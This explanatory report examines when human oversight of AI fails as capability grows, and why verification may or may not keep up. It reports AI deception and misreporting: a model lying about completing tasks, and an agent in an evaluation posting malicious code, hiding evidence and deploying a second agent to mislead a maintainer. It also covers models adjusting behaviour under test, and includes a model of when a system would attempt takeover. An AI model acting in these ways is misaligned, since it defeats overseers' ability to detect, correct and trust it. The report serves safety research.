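# The capability threshold at which human oversight of AI systems stops working, and why it is hard to locate

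## What does it mean for human oversight to stop working?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people observe what the system does, judge whether it is acceptable, and correct it when it is not. Most plans for using AI safely depend on it at some stage. Developers hire people to grade a model's answers during training, testers probe the model before release, and vendors advise users to check its work. The AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, also relies on oversight, requiring providers to build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text of that rule, includes spotting malfunctions, overriding an output and stopping the system among the things overseers must be able to do. The duty applies from December 2027 for listed uses such as biometric identification, and from August 2028 for AI inside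 products that other EU safety law already covers, according to the annotated *Article 14* on the AI Act Documents site.

Human oversight assumes that the people checking an AI system can tell its good actions from its bad ones. Many researchers expect that ability to run out as systems become more capable than the people who check them, but nobody has shown at what level this happens. This report calls that level the oversight threshold. Defining what counts as crossing it takes care, because "oversight" covers several activities that can fail separately.

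### Observing, judging and correcting

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop in which the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides what to do, intervenes, and then monitors the effect of the intervention. In its radiology example, an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on a head scan and attaches a probability. A radiologist reviews the scan and the mark, concludes that the tool has made an error that endangers the patient, and changes the report. A clinical safety officer watches the same tool across many patients for patterns in its mistakes, and a clinical lead can suspend it for a whole class of cases. All three oversee the tool, though they work at different speeds and see different information.

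An overseer is whoever does the judging, whether that is one person, a team, or people with AI tools. The overseer often has another job to do as well. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that the user of an AI agent (a system that carries out many steps of a task with little direction) has to pursue their own goal while approving the agent's actions. They also point out that people who face a stream of approval requests stop paying close attention to them.

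The loop differs at each stage of a model's life. In training, raters score outputs and the scores adjust the model automatically, so a wrong score is itself a wrong correction. In testing before release, people set the model tasks and try to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming). The correction might be more training, an added safeguard, or a decision to hold the model back. Testers cannot cover everything, because developers build agents to be flexible and, as Mitchell and colleagues note, no one can list every sequence of actions an agent might take. Reviewers have to catch the remaining problems once the model is in use, as when a programmer reads a proposed code change or a clinician reads a summary, and rejects or repairs it. This correction can come too late, for instance if an agent has already deleted files.

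Developers combine these stages on purpose, a strategy that the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. They put safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does less damage. But the stages are only partly independent, because a kind of error that people cannot recognise will get past the rater, the tester and the reviewer.

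### Oversight and control

Regulations and standards often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish them in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. They use "control" for operational measures that act before or during an event to prevent a failure. Oversight either acts after the event or works at the level of policy and governance, to detect failures, remedy them, or create incentives to avoid the next one. For example, a car's fuel injector runs too fast for anyone to watch, so engineers control it by setting its limits in advance. An auditor who reviews the logs afterwards is doing oversight.

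Manheim and Homewood classify some practices in surprising ways. They count red-teaming as oversight because it finds a problem without fixing it, and the effect of training a model on human feedback as control because it narrows what the model will do before anyone uses it. They also count the "human in the loop", who approves actions as they happen, as a form of control, although companies and lawmakers usually call that oversight. The everyday sense of oversight (observe, judge, correct) covers both of their categories, because correcting something in time to prevent harm is an act of control. They acknowledge that preventive oversight ultimately needs control.

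The distinction between oversight and control matters because the threshold concerns human judgement, and some controls work without it. A sandbox can cut a program off from the internet even if nobody understands the program, whereas a reviewer's verdict is worthless if the reviewer cannot understand what they are reading. Oversight could therefore stop working while some controls still held, leaving people to rely on those controls alone. Manheim and Homewood do not find that reassuring, because control requires a well-understood system and limits that can be defined in advance, and general-purpose AI does not reliably offer either. They consider the ability to detect failures the one indispensable part of oversight.

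### The threshold

Detection is something one can put a number on, at least in principle. Let *c* stand for the capability of the system. Let *D(c)* be the share of serious errors or harmful actions that a given overseer catches when the system has capability *c*, and let *r* be the share that the overseer has to catch for the situation to be acceptable. The oversight threshold is the level of *c* above which *D(c)* stays below *r*. In symbols:

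*c\** = the lowest *c* such that *D(c′)* < *r* for every *c′* > *c*

The word "stays" excludes temporary drops in *D*. If a new model confuses its reviewers for six months and they then learn its habits, *D* has dipped and recovered, and the threshold lies at a higher capability. *D* may decline gradually throughout, and the threshold is a single point only because *r* sets a cutoff. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) similarly describes a break with no sharp edge, which comes where an oversight body can no longer evaluate the agent independently and well enough to keep governance going. The related "Cognitive Integrity Threshold" of Lin and colleagues concerns human understanding instead of AI capability. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes it as the minimum level of understanding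 below which oversight becomes empty.

Manheim and Homewood suggest measuring supervision as coverage times detection times remediation. Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewers read half of what a system produces, recognise 80% of the serious errors in what they read, and repair 90% of those. They have dealt with 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36% of the serious errors. *D* can therefore fall simply because there is more work to review, even if the work is no harder to understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues warn that volume may overwhelm human review long before the output passes expert understanding.

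A catch rate also means little without the false alarm rate, because an overseer who rejects everything has a *D* of 100% and is useless. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) addresses this with signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish signals from noise. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses the same theory to separate a person's ability to judge whether AI advice is correct from their general readiness to accept it, whatever its quality. Only the ability to judge advice is useful for oversight, so any comparison of *D* between systems has to hold the false alarm rate roughly constant.

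### Why there is no single threshold

The figures in the following table are invented. They give the percentage of serious errors that an overseer catches in the work of AI coding systems at five levels of capability. The example assumes that *D* keeps falling beyond level 5.

| Invented case | *D*(1) | *D*(2) | *D*(3) | *D*(4) | *D*(5) | *r* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced programmer, short functions | 98 | 92 | 80 | 60 | 35 | 75 | between 3 and 4 |
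| Different task: changes across a large codebase | 90 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 15 | 75 | between 1 and 2 |
| Different overseer: a novice | 88 | 78 | 60 | 35 | 15 | 75 | between 2 and 3 |
| Better tools: software that points to suspect lines | 99 | 96 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 75 | between 4 and 5 |
| Higher stakes: code for a medical pump | 98 | 92 | 80 | 60 | 35 | 95 | between 1 and 2 |
| A system that hides its errors | 95 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 5 | 75 | between 2 and 3 |

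In the medical-pump case, the programmer's skill is the same as before, and the change in *r* alone lowers the threshold by two levels. European law is loosely similar. The AI Act requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", but gives no figure. For remote biometric identification, it generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

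Manheim and Homewood observe that reviewers miss errors either because they are fallible or because they lack the understanding to see that kind of failure, and more review helps only with fallibility. If two reviewers each catch 80% of errors and their misses are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%. If both miss the same 20% because neither understands those errors, together they still catch only 80%. The errors that worry people most about very capable systems are of this second kind, so hiring more reviewers may not raise the threshold much.

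There is evidence that *D* varies this much. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers built short Python functions with a coding agent. In some tasks, the researchers had arranged for the agent's code to contain a defect that passed the supplied checks. The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. One function was supposed to merge overlapping scheduled classes in a room but also merged back-to-back ones, and one programmer in twelve caught the defect. Another ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and nine in twelve caught that. Self-described beginners caught 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%. Programmers readily noticed problems that made a check fail.

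The groups are small (six beginners and seven advanced programmers), so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But the agent was the same throughout, so *c* was fixed, and the catch rate still ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. *D(c)* therefore stands for a family of curves, and anyone who quotes a single threshold has picked one of them without saying so.

In the experiment, the loop broke mostly at the observing stage. In 34 of the 43 misses, the programmer never produced any evidence that could have exposed the defect. In five, the programmer had the evidence but misread it, and in the other four, the programmer recognised the defect but failed to repair it. The programmers who missed defects mostly believed they had checked, and they rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the misses.

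### Honest errors and concealed ones

An honest error is a mistake that a system makes without trying to mislead anyone. A concealed error is one that the system acts to hide, and deliberate sabotage is the extreme case. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that even without sabotage, honest errors could produce a disastrously wrong safety assessment.

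Training on human approval tends to remove the errors that raters notice and leave the ones they miss. After enough of it, the remaining errors cluster in the reviewers' blind spots, as if someone had hidden them there, although nobody did. Some current behaviour goes further. Bowkis and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. They add that many errors of this kind are still fairly easy to catch.

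The difference matters for *D* because honest errors are not placed to avoid the reviewer, so a reviewer with decent average skill will find a decent share of them. A system that conceals its errors can put them where this particular reviewer does not look, which makes the reviewer's weakest spot matter more than their average skill. A catch rate from one setting therefore does not carry over to the other. The defects in the Python experiment were honest in this sense because the agent was not trying to hide them.

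### Doing the work and judging it

A system can do something people cannot do without it being true that people cannot tell whether it did it well, and the reverse is also possible, though people often confuse the two conditions. No one can find the prime factors of a 200-digit number by hand, yet anyone with a computer can check proposed factors by multiplying them together. Conversely, the silent defects were in short functions, well within ordinary professional ability, and most of the defects still went undetected.

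Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which do not. A mathematical proof is crisp. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The trouble lies with "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which people systematically misjudge. Bowkis and colleagues give the historical example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. Those physicists were competent, but for decades they were bad at telling whether this theory was right.

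*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that the two conditions are harder to separate in practice. With a narrow tool, a person only has to judge whether the output makes sense in a wider context they know. A general-purpose system takes over the analysis itself, so checking it properly means redoing the work it was meant to save. This argument is persuasive for tasks like summarizing thousands of documents, but plainly wrong for factoring. It is an open question how much important work resembles each.

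Superhuman performance does not by itself mean that oversight has failed. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes that people build many AI systems to make better decisions than human experts do. *D(c)* measures only whether the overseer can tell good decisions from bad ones.

We can't yet put a number on this threshold because we don't know how *D(c)* changes as *c* rises or how to measure *c*. There are arguments that *D(c)* must fall once a system becomes more capable than its overseers, but the Python experiment supplies values at only one level of capability, so it can't show how *D(c)* changes or whether better tools could keep it high. As for measuring *c*, the levels 1 to 5 in the table are made up, and the best-known real candidate, the time horizon, rates systems by the length of the human tasks they can complete, not by how hard their work is to judge.

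## Why would oversight fail once a system exceeds human ability?

The argument that overseers must eventually miss too much has four premises:

1. Developers train and correct AI systems by relying on human judgement of what the systems do.
2. Human judgement is reliable only where the judge can tell good work from bad.
3. As systems become more capable, more of what they do falls outside that range.
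4. Outside that range, training rewards whatever looks good to the judge, including bad work that looks good.

If all four assumptions are true, *D(c)* falls as capability rises, and training speeds up the fall by favouring errors that reviewers don't notice. But *D* falls permanently below the required catch rate *r* only if nothing raises it again. The argument therefore needs a fifth, rarely stated assumption that better tools and methods will not widen the overseer's range as fast as systems outgrow it. Even with that assumption, the argument does not identify the capability level at which oversight fails.

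### From Wiener to the Hinton Lectures

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) made an early version of the argument, based on speed. He argued that a machine can finish its task before people understand what it is doing, so their criticism comes too late to matter, even if they could eventually understand any machine they build. An operator in this position may have an off switch but doesn't know when to press it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because the body sends no information about its own position.

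Wiener had in mind real machines, such as checkers programs that learned to beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He also worried about a machine that learned to fight a nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, since fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country to win by those rules.

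Paul Christiano has described how modern machine learning systems can score well without doing what people want. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. In a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*, he argued that machine learning makes it much easier to get things people can measure than things they can't. For example, a system meant to reduce crime but scored on reported crime can do well by discouraging complaints. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report he wrote with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault, with a camera pointed at the diamond. If training rewards the system whenever the camera shows the diamond, the system earns the same reward for holding a picture of the diamond in front of the lens as for protecting the real one.

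In July 2023 OpenAI set up a superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The company said in its announcement that people would not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, so techniques such as RLHF would not scale to superintelligence. It gave the team four years to solve this problem and promised them 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Leike said at the time that he did not know how to align a vastly smarter system, and that aligning the next generation of models was a substantially easier problem. Both leaders left in May 2024, with Leike complaining publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety, and the company disbanded the team.

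Christiano (2023) introduced *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a workshop talk about his concerns, as "a little bit on the crazier end". He was blunter in November 2026 in the Hinton Lectures, an annual series on AI in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening claim of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems would make the decisions on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

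*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports an argument that RLHF rewards a system for getting a high score rather than for helping people, and that systems are learning to game the scoring. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, compared supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult.

*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with Christiano, summarises his expectations. He thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. That puts the worst of the trouble a few generations ahead, which may not be long. He estimates a chance of about one in three that superintelligence arrives within a year if developers don't slow down. These are one expert's personal odds and aren't based on any measurement of where oversight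 fails.

### Training without human raters

Much AI training involves no human rater. A program can run a model's code against tests, and a proof checker can accept or reject its proofs. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, learned Go by playing against itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's site, that the system surpassed human knowledge of the game in about a day.

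Human judgement is still needed, because someone has to write the tests. The defects in the Python experiment all passed the supplied checks, so training a model to pass those checks would not have discouraged such defects. If AI models do the grading, someone still has to decide whether the grader is right. The first premise therefore holds in a weaker form, in which people judge either the work or the measure of the work. Winning is a perfect measure in Go because it is all that anyone wants from the system, but in most tasks, as in Wiener's war game, the measure does not fully capture what people want.

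Correcting a system after training can depend less on judging each piece of its work. Developers have safeguards meant for models they don't trust, though the designers expect these to work only over a limited range of capability.

### Grading a stronger chess player

Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* uses chess to show how human judges can lose the ability to evaluate a system as it improves. In 1970, the program Mac Hack VI played decently but could not compete with grandmasters. Grandmasters could have graded the moves of such programs, and for decades their grades would have matched the programs' real strength. By the late 1990s, this method would have stopped working, because the moves grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won. A decade later, every serious engine was better than the best humans, and human grades would have been useless for measuring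 an engine's strength.

A hypothetical example shows how the grades go wrong. A grandmaster looks at 100 chess positions, each with one best move, and finds that move in 80 of them. The grandmaster then marks an engine's move as correct if it matches their own choice.

| Invented engine | Best moves found | Highest possible mark from the grandmaster |
|---|---|---|
| Weak engine | 40 | 60 |
| Copy of the grandmaster | 80 | 100 |
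| Perfect engine | 100 | 80 |

The weak engine can match the grandmaster on 40 good moves and on the 20 positions where the grandmaster is wrong, so it can't score above 60. The grades correctly rank it last, but they also rank the copy above the perfect engine. Training the perfect engine on these grades would teach it the grandmaster's mistakes.

Chess programmers avoided this problem by having engines play each other. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for safe development, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) put the best engine of 2024 at an Elo rating of 3643, against Magnus Carlsen's human record of 2882. The difference between two Elo ratings predicts how often each player wins, and they calculate that the engine would win 98.8% of the time. The engine and human ratings come from separate pools of players, so the figure is rough, but nobody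 doubts that the engine would win. Such contests also show when the engines pulled ahead. Manheim notes that they did not become far better than the top grandmasters until about a decade after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

This works because chess has an agreed winner. A beginner can confirm a checkmate without understanding any of the moves that led to it. Games are also easy to repeat, and a loss hurts nobody. The grandmasters could no longer judge the moves, but they could learn what they wanted to know from the result.

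Medicine often has no clear result that shows whether an AI system was right. Manheim imagines a system that finds cancer on a scan where no doctor can see it. If developers grade it against doctors' labels, the correct diagnosis counts as an error and the better system gets a worse score. The mistake may be discovered when the patient develops visible cancer a year later, but only if somebody goes back and checks. Treatment recommendations are even harder to check. If a system recommends a drug that doctors believe is wrong for the patient, they will refuse to give it, so no outcome will show who was right. A clinical trial could settle the question for one drug, but doctors would first have to agree to give patients a treatment they thought was bad.

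Competition between AI systems doesn't fix this by itself. Two systems can argue about a medical treatment, but without a clear winning condition like checkmate, a person still has to decide which one won. The same is true of economic policy and of whether a new AI model is safe to release. The results may take years to arrive, people may disagree about what counts as success, and there may be only one attempt.

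### Work that people cannot follow

The third premise is that more of a system's work will be like this as the system improves. Yudkowsky makes the most forceful case for this in the MIRI essay. A powerful AI considers options that people never thought of, and its outputs act on a world that nobody fully understands, so a person cannot tell from inspecting an output whether its consequences will be good. He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century. They could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold, because they don't know the physics. Yudkowsky concludes that if you can foresee everything an AI's plan will do, the AI is much weaker than people in that domain.

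Oversight doesn't require full foresight, which is only available for weak systems. A reviewer can spot a serious error in a plan without knowing all of the plan's effects, and some work is far easier to check than to produce. Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with a harder task, which is stopping everyone else from building a dangerous AI. He doubts that any output people could check would be powerful enough to do that. Even if he is right, a hospital might still be able to check its software.

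People often rely on experts more able than themselves. A patient can't grade a surgeon's technique but can ask about survival rates or get a second opinion. These methods work because somebody else can judge the surgery, or because anyone can see whether the patient lived. They are less reassuring if the expert's aims differ from the patient's. Wiener suspected that clever Greek slaves in Rome often ended up directing the less intelligent men who owned them. Field reports Hinton as saying that there are few examples in nature of less intelligent systems controlling more intelligent ones. These are only analogies, and we can't tell from either how large a gap in intelligence would be too large for oversight to work.

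A more capable system may also make fewer honest errors, which could matter more than the falling catch rate. Suppose a system makes 100 serious errors in a thousand tasks and reviewers catch 90% of them, so 10 get through. Its successor makes 8 errors on the same tasks and reviewers catch half, so 4 get through. Users are better off with the successor even though *D* has dropped from 90% to 50%.

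The reviewers can't tell how many errors they missed. If they caught 4 errors in the successor's work, it may have made only those 4, or it may have made 40 and they noticed one in ten, missing 36. They can distinguish the two cases only with ground truth, meaning correct answers known independently of the reviewers and the system.

### What training rewards

The claim that training rewards what looks good has some simple mathematics behind it. Let *R* be the rating an answer gets, *Q* its real quality and *E* the rater's error, so that *R* = *Q* + *E*. Suppose that *Q* and *E* vary independently, each following a bell curve around zero. Then the quality to expect from an answer with rating *R* is

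expected *Q* = *R* × var(*Q*) / (var(*Q*) + var(*E*))

where var is the variance, the square of the typical spread. If the spread of the errors is a third of the spread in quality, the fraction is 1 / (1 + 1/9), or 90%, and a high rating mostly reflects good work. If the errors spread three times as widely as the quality, the fraction is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, and a developer who keeps the top-rated answers is mostly keeping the raters' mistakes.

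That calculation overstates the raters' reliability because it treats their errors as random. Yudkowsky argues in the MIRI essay that human raters make regular, predictable errors. A model that predicts ratings perfectly has to predict those errors too. A system trained to maximise ratings can learn to cause them, so its ratings can rise while the quality of its work falls.

OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) offers experimental evidence on the other side. It tested whether a strong model has to inherit the mistakes of a weak supervisor, using a smaller model in place of the human. A model at the level of GPT-2 labelled examples, and the researchers trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. GPT-4 then performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 and solved hard problems that the supervisor had got wrong, whereas simply copying the supervisor would have dropped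 it to the level of GPT-2. Presumably GPT-4 already knew how to do the tasks, and the labels mainly had to indicate which task the researchers wanted.

This is evidence that a student can sometimes outgrow its judge. But the method did not work on the human preference data used for ChatGPT, the closest of the team's tests to RLHF. GPT-4 may also have ignored the small model's mistakes because they were hard to predict, whereas a model trained on vast amounts of human writing has had a lot of practice predicting human mistakes. The researchers could also measure success only because they had the right answers.

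Present-day models are some evidence that training on ratings works. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current language models "pretty well aligned", though he remains very worried about future ones. The researcher Quintin Pope was more optimistic, saying in an interview with Liron Shapira that he thought alignment "has been basically solved". Today's good behaviour comes from training in which people could judge much of the work, and much of the disagreement is about how safe it is to expect the same behaviour where they can't.

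### Sudden or gradual failure

Even if all the premises hold, the catch rate could fall gradually over several generations of models, giving people time to react, or it could collapse between one model and the next. Yudkowsky expects a collapse. He mainly argues in the MIRI essay that people have to get a dangerously capable AI right on the "first critical try", because a bad enough failure would leave nobody to learn from it. Everything they know beforehand comes from weaker systems, and he expects many of the worst problems not to appear in them.

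An attempted takeover is one such problem. A system that wants to get rid of its overseers has nothing to gain from trying while it expects to lose, and until then it does better by behaving well. Let *p* be its chance of success, *G* what it gains if it succeeds, and *L* what it loses if it fails and the developers retrain it or shut it down. Trying pays only when

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or equivalently *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

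If failure is four times as bad for the system as success is good, the system attempts a takeover only once *p*, its chance of success, exceeds 80%. If *p* is 50%, 65%, 78% and 84% for four successive models, testers would see good behaviour from the first three and an attempted takeover from the fourth, even though the last rise in *p* was the smallest. A smooth increase in ability can therefore lead to a sudden change in behaviour.

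This assumes that the system's aims conflict with its overseers', that it plans well ahead and that it estimates its chances accurately. A less careful system would act too early and reveal its aims. Some systems already conceal things clumsily. Field relates an example that Christiano took from an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. It hid the evidence from the software's maintainer and set up a second agent, which posed as a user and helped persuade the maintainer that the request was reasonable.

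The agent was covering up how it had done an assigned task, a much smaller deception than plotting against its overseers. Still, deception appeared at a lower level of capability than Yudkowsky's essay suggests, where researchers can study it. But they can only study the cases they find. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes Christiano as saying that systems can notice a test and are already adjusting their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. Training against the deception that testers detect may also leave undetected kinds in place.

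Yudkowsky's other argument for abruptness comes from human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, and for tens of thousands of years their behaviour roughly served that end. Then technology advanced in a burst, people invented contraception, and their behaviour stopped serving it. Pope replies, in an essay that Shapira links to, that the burst had a special cause. Evolution changed brains very slowly, and once people could pass on knowledge through culture, they learned far faster than evolution could adapt. Developers train a model's abilities directly, so he doesn't expect a similar gap. His reply weakens the analogy but doesn't address the argument about when a takeover attempt becomes worthwhile.

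In Google DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues agree that supervision gets harder as a system pulls further ahead of its overseer, and they see no reason for progress to stop at human level. But they assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capability will not make large jumps when inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. If so, developers can test their methods on each generation, fix what breaks, and prepare only for the next several steps up in scale. The plan covers systems that match or exceed the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it leaves the new risks of superintelligence to future work.

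The history of games gives some support to both sides. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) notes that within a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Chess engines took about a decade to go from beating the world champion to far surpassing him. Both cases show how fast ability grew, but neither tested whether people could catch a harmful move.

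Continuity, as Shah and colleagues define it, also doesn't limit how fast AI can progress. They cite estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, and that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every eight months. Together, these trends multiply effective computing power by about 11 each year (4 × 2^1.5). Shah and colleagues also find it plausible that AI will speed up AI research.

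What an overseer experiences is the product of two rates:

fall in *D* per month = fall in *D* per unit of capability × units of capability gained per month

If *D* falls by 10 points per unit of capability, it drops from 90% to 70% in two years when capability grows by one unit a year, and in two months when capability grows by one unit a month. A company that needs three months to test its reviewers would detect the slower decline before *D* reached 70%, but not the faster one. According to Gibbs, Christiano, speaking in Toronto, described something like the faster case, in which AI goes from fairly moderate effects to "superhuman" in a few months. He wants developers to slow down now, before they need to.

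Longtime researchers still disagree about how hard the problem is. In an August 2026 debate, transcribed by gustaf (2026) in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond the reach of current human institutions. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, signalled strong disagreement. But in an interview with Tom Reed that June, Irving expected a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. He thought the leading companies' plans could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would.

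Whether oversight fails suddenly probably depends on the kind of error. It is reasonable to expect reviewers to get worse at catching honest errors gradually, so testing them on each new model should show the catch rate falling before it gets too low. But if a system starts hiding errors only once doing so benefits it, the same tests could show no problem until the model at which oversight fails.

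## Is checking work easier than doing it?

A reviewer's catch rate doesn't have to fall as a system improves unless the system's work also gets harder to check. Some work stays easy to check however hard it was to produce. The verification gap is the difference between the effort of producing a piece of work and the effort of checking it. Where this gap is wide, people can keep overseeing a system long after they can no longer match it, which is the main reason to think that oversight could outlast human superiority.

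One way to find the prime factors of 8,051 by hand is to divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes. The first one that works is 83, on the 23rd attempt. Someone given the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. The gap widens quickly for larger numbers. Multiplying two 100-digit primes by the school method takes about 10,000 single-digit multiplications, whereas trying every prime up to the smaller factor would take any computer longer than the age of the universe. Much better factoring methods exist, but on ordinary computers the work they require still grows far faster than the work of multiplying.

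A person can check a number's proposed factors by multiplying them together, even if a machine found them by a method that no human would understand.

### Problems with quick checks

Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, sorts problems by how the work of solving or checking them grows with the length of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. The class NP contains the problems where a "yes" comes with evidence, called a witness, that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, "Can this school fit its classes into 30 hours without a clash?" is in NP because a timetable without clashes is a witness. Computer scientists have long believed that NP includes problems outside P, which would mean that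 some problems are harder to solve than to check.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares these classes to ways of training an AI system. If people can do a task themselves, they can show the system what to do, which corresponds to P. If they can't do it but can recognise success, as with a robot's backflip, they can reward the system for succeeding. This corresponds to NP, and it lets the system become better at the task than the people training it.

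NP guarantees a quick check only for "yes" answers. If somebody says that no clash-free timetable exists, there may be no short proof of it. Reviewers of AI work face the same problem. A programmer can confirm a reported bug by running the program on the input that triggers it, but has no equally simple way to confirm that a program has no bugs. Overseers usually need to know that nothing is seriously wrong, which is the harder kind of claim to check.

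### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematicians can sometimes get that kind of assurance from a formal proof, which Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines as a proof that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof has far too many steps to check by hand, so software checks them. The best-known system is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean is built around a small trusted program, the kernel, which has to check every proof before anyone relies on it. The kernel replaces human judgement of each step, so the proof's author doesn't need to be reliable.

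People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes it in two lines of Lean that look right but leave out the word "positive". Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would notice this mistake when nobody could prove the theorem. A mistake that made the statement true but weaker than intended would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

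In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said the code proved more than that, but a reader who saw Lean code next to a paper could easily assume that it covered the main result.

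Checking the statement can itself take a lot of work. Axiom, an AI mathematics company, has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the "sporadic" groups. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem from them. That is reasonable, since a wrong list would probably make the theorem false, but it means relying on the system's success to judge whether it proved the right statement.

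A correct formal proof also doesn't guarantee that the written proof people read is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system translating a written argument into Lean can change the argument's meaning until Lean accepts it. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one.

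### How people checked the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's Claude model. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, and Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that it came without a human-readable paper.

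The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, certified the proof a day later. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through four criteria from Buzzard's post:

1. **The statement is correct.** Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
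3. **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.
4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several other checkers by different developers in different programming languages.

The volunteers ran the checkers on an inert copy of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own check. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

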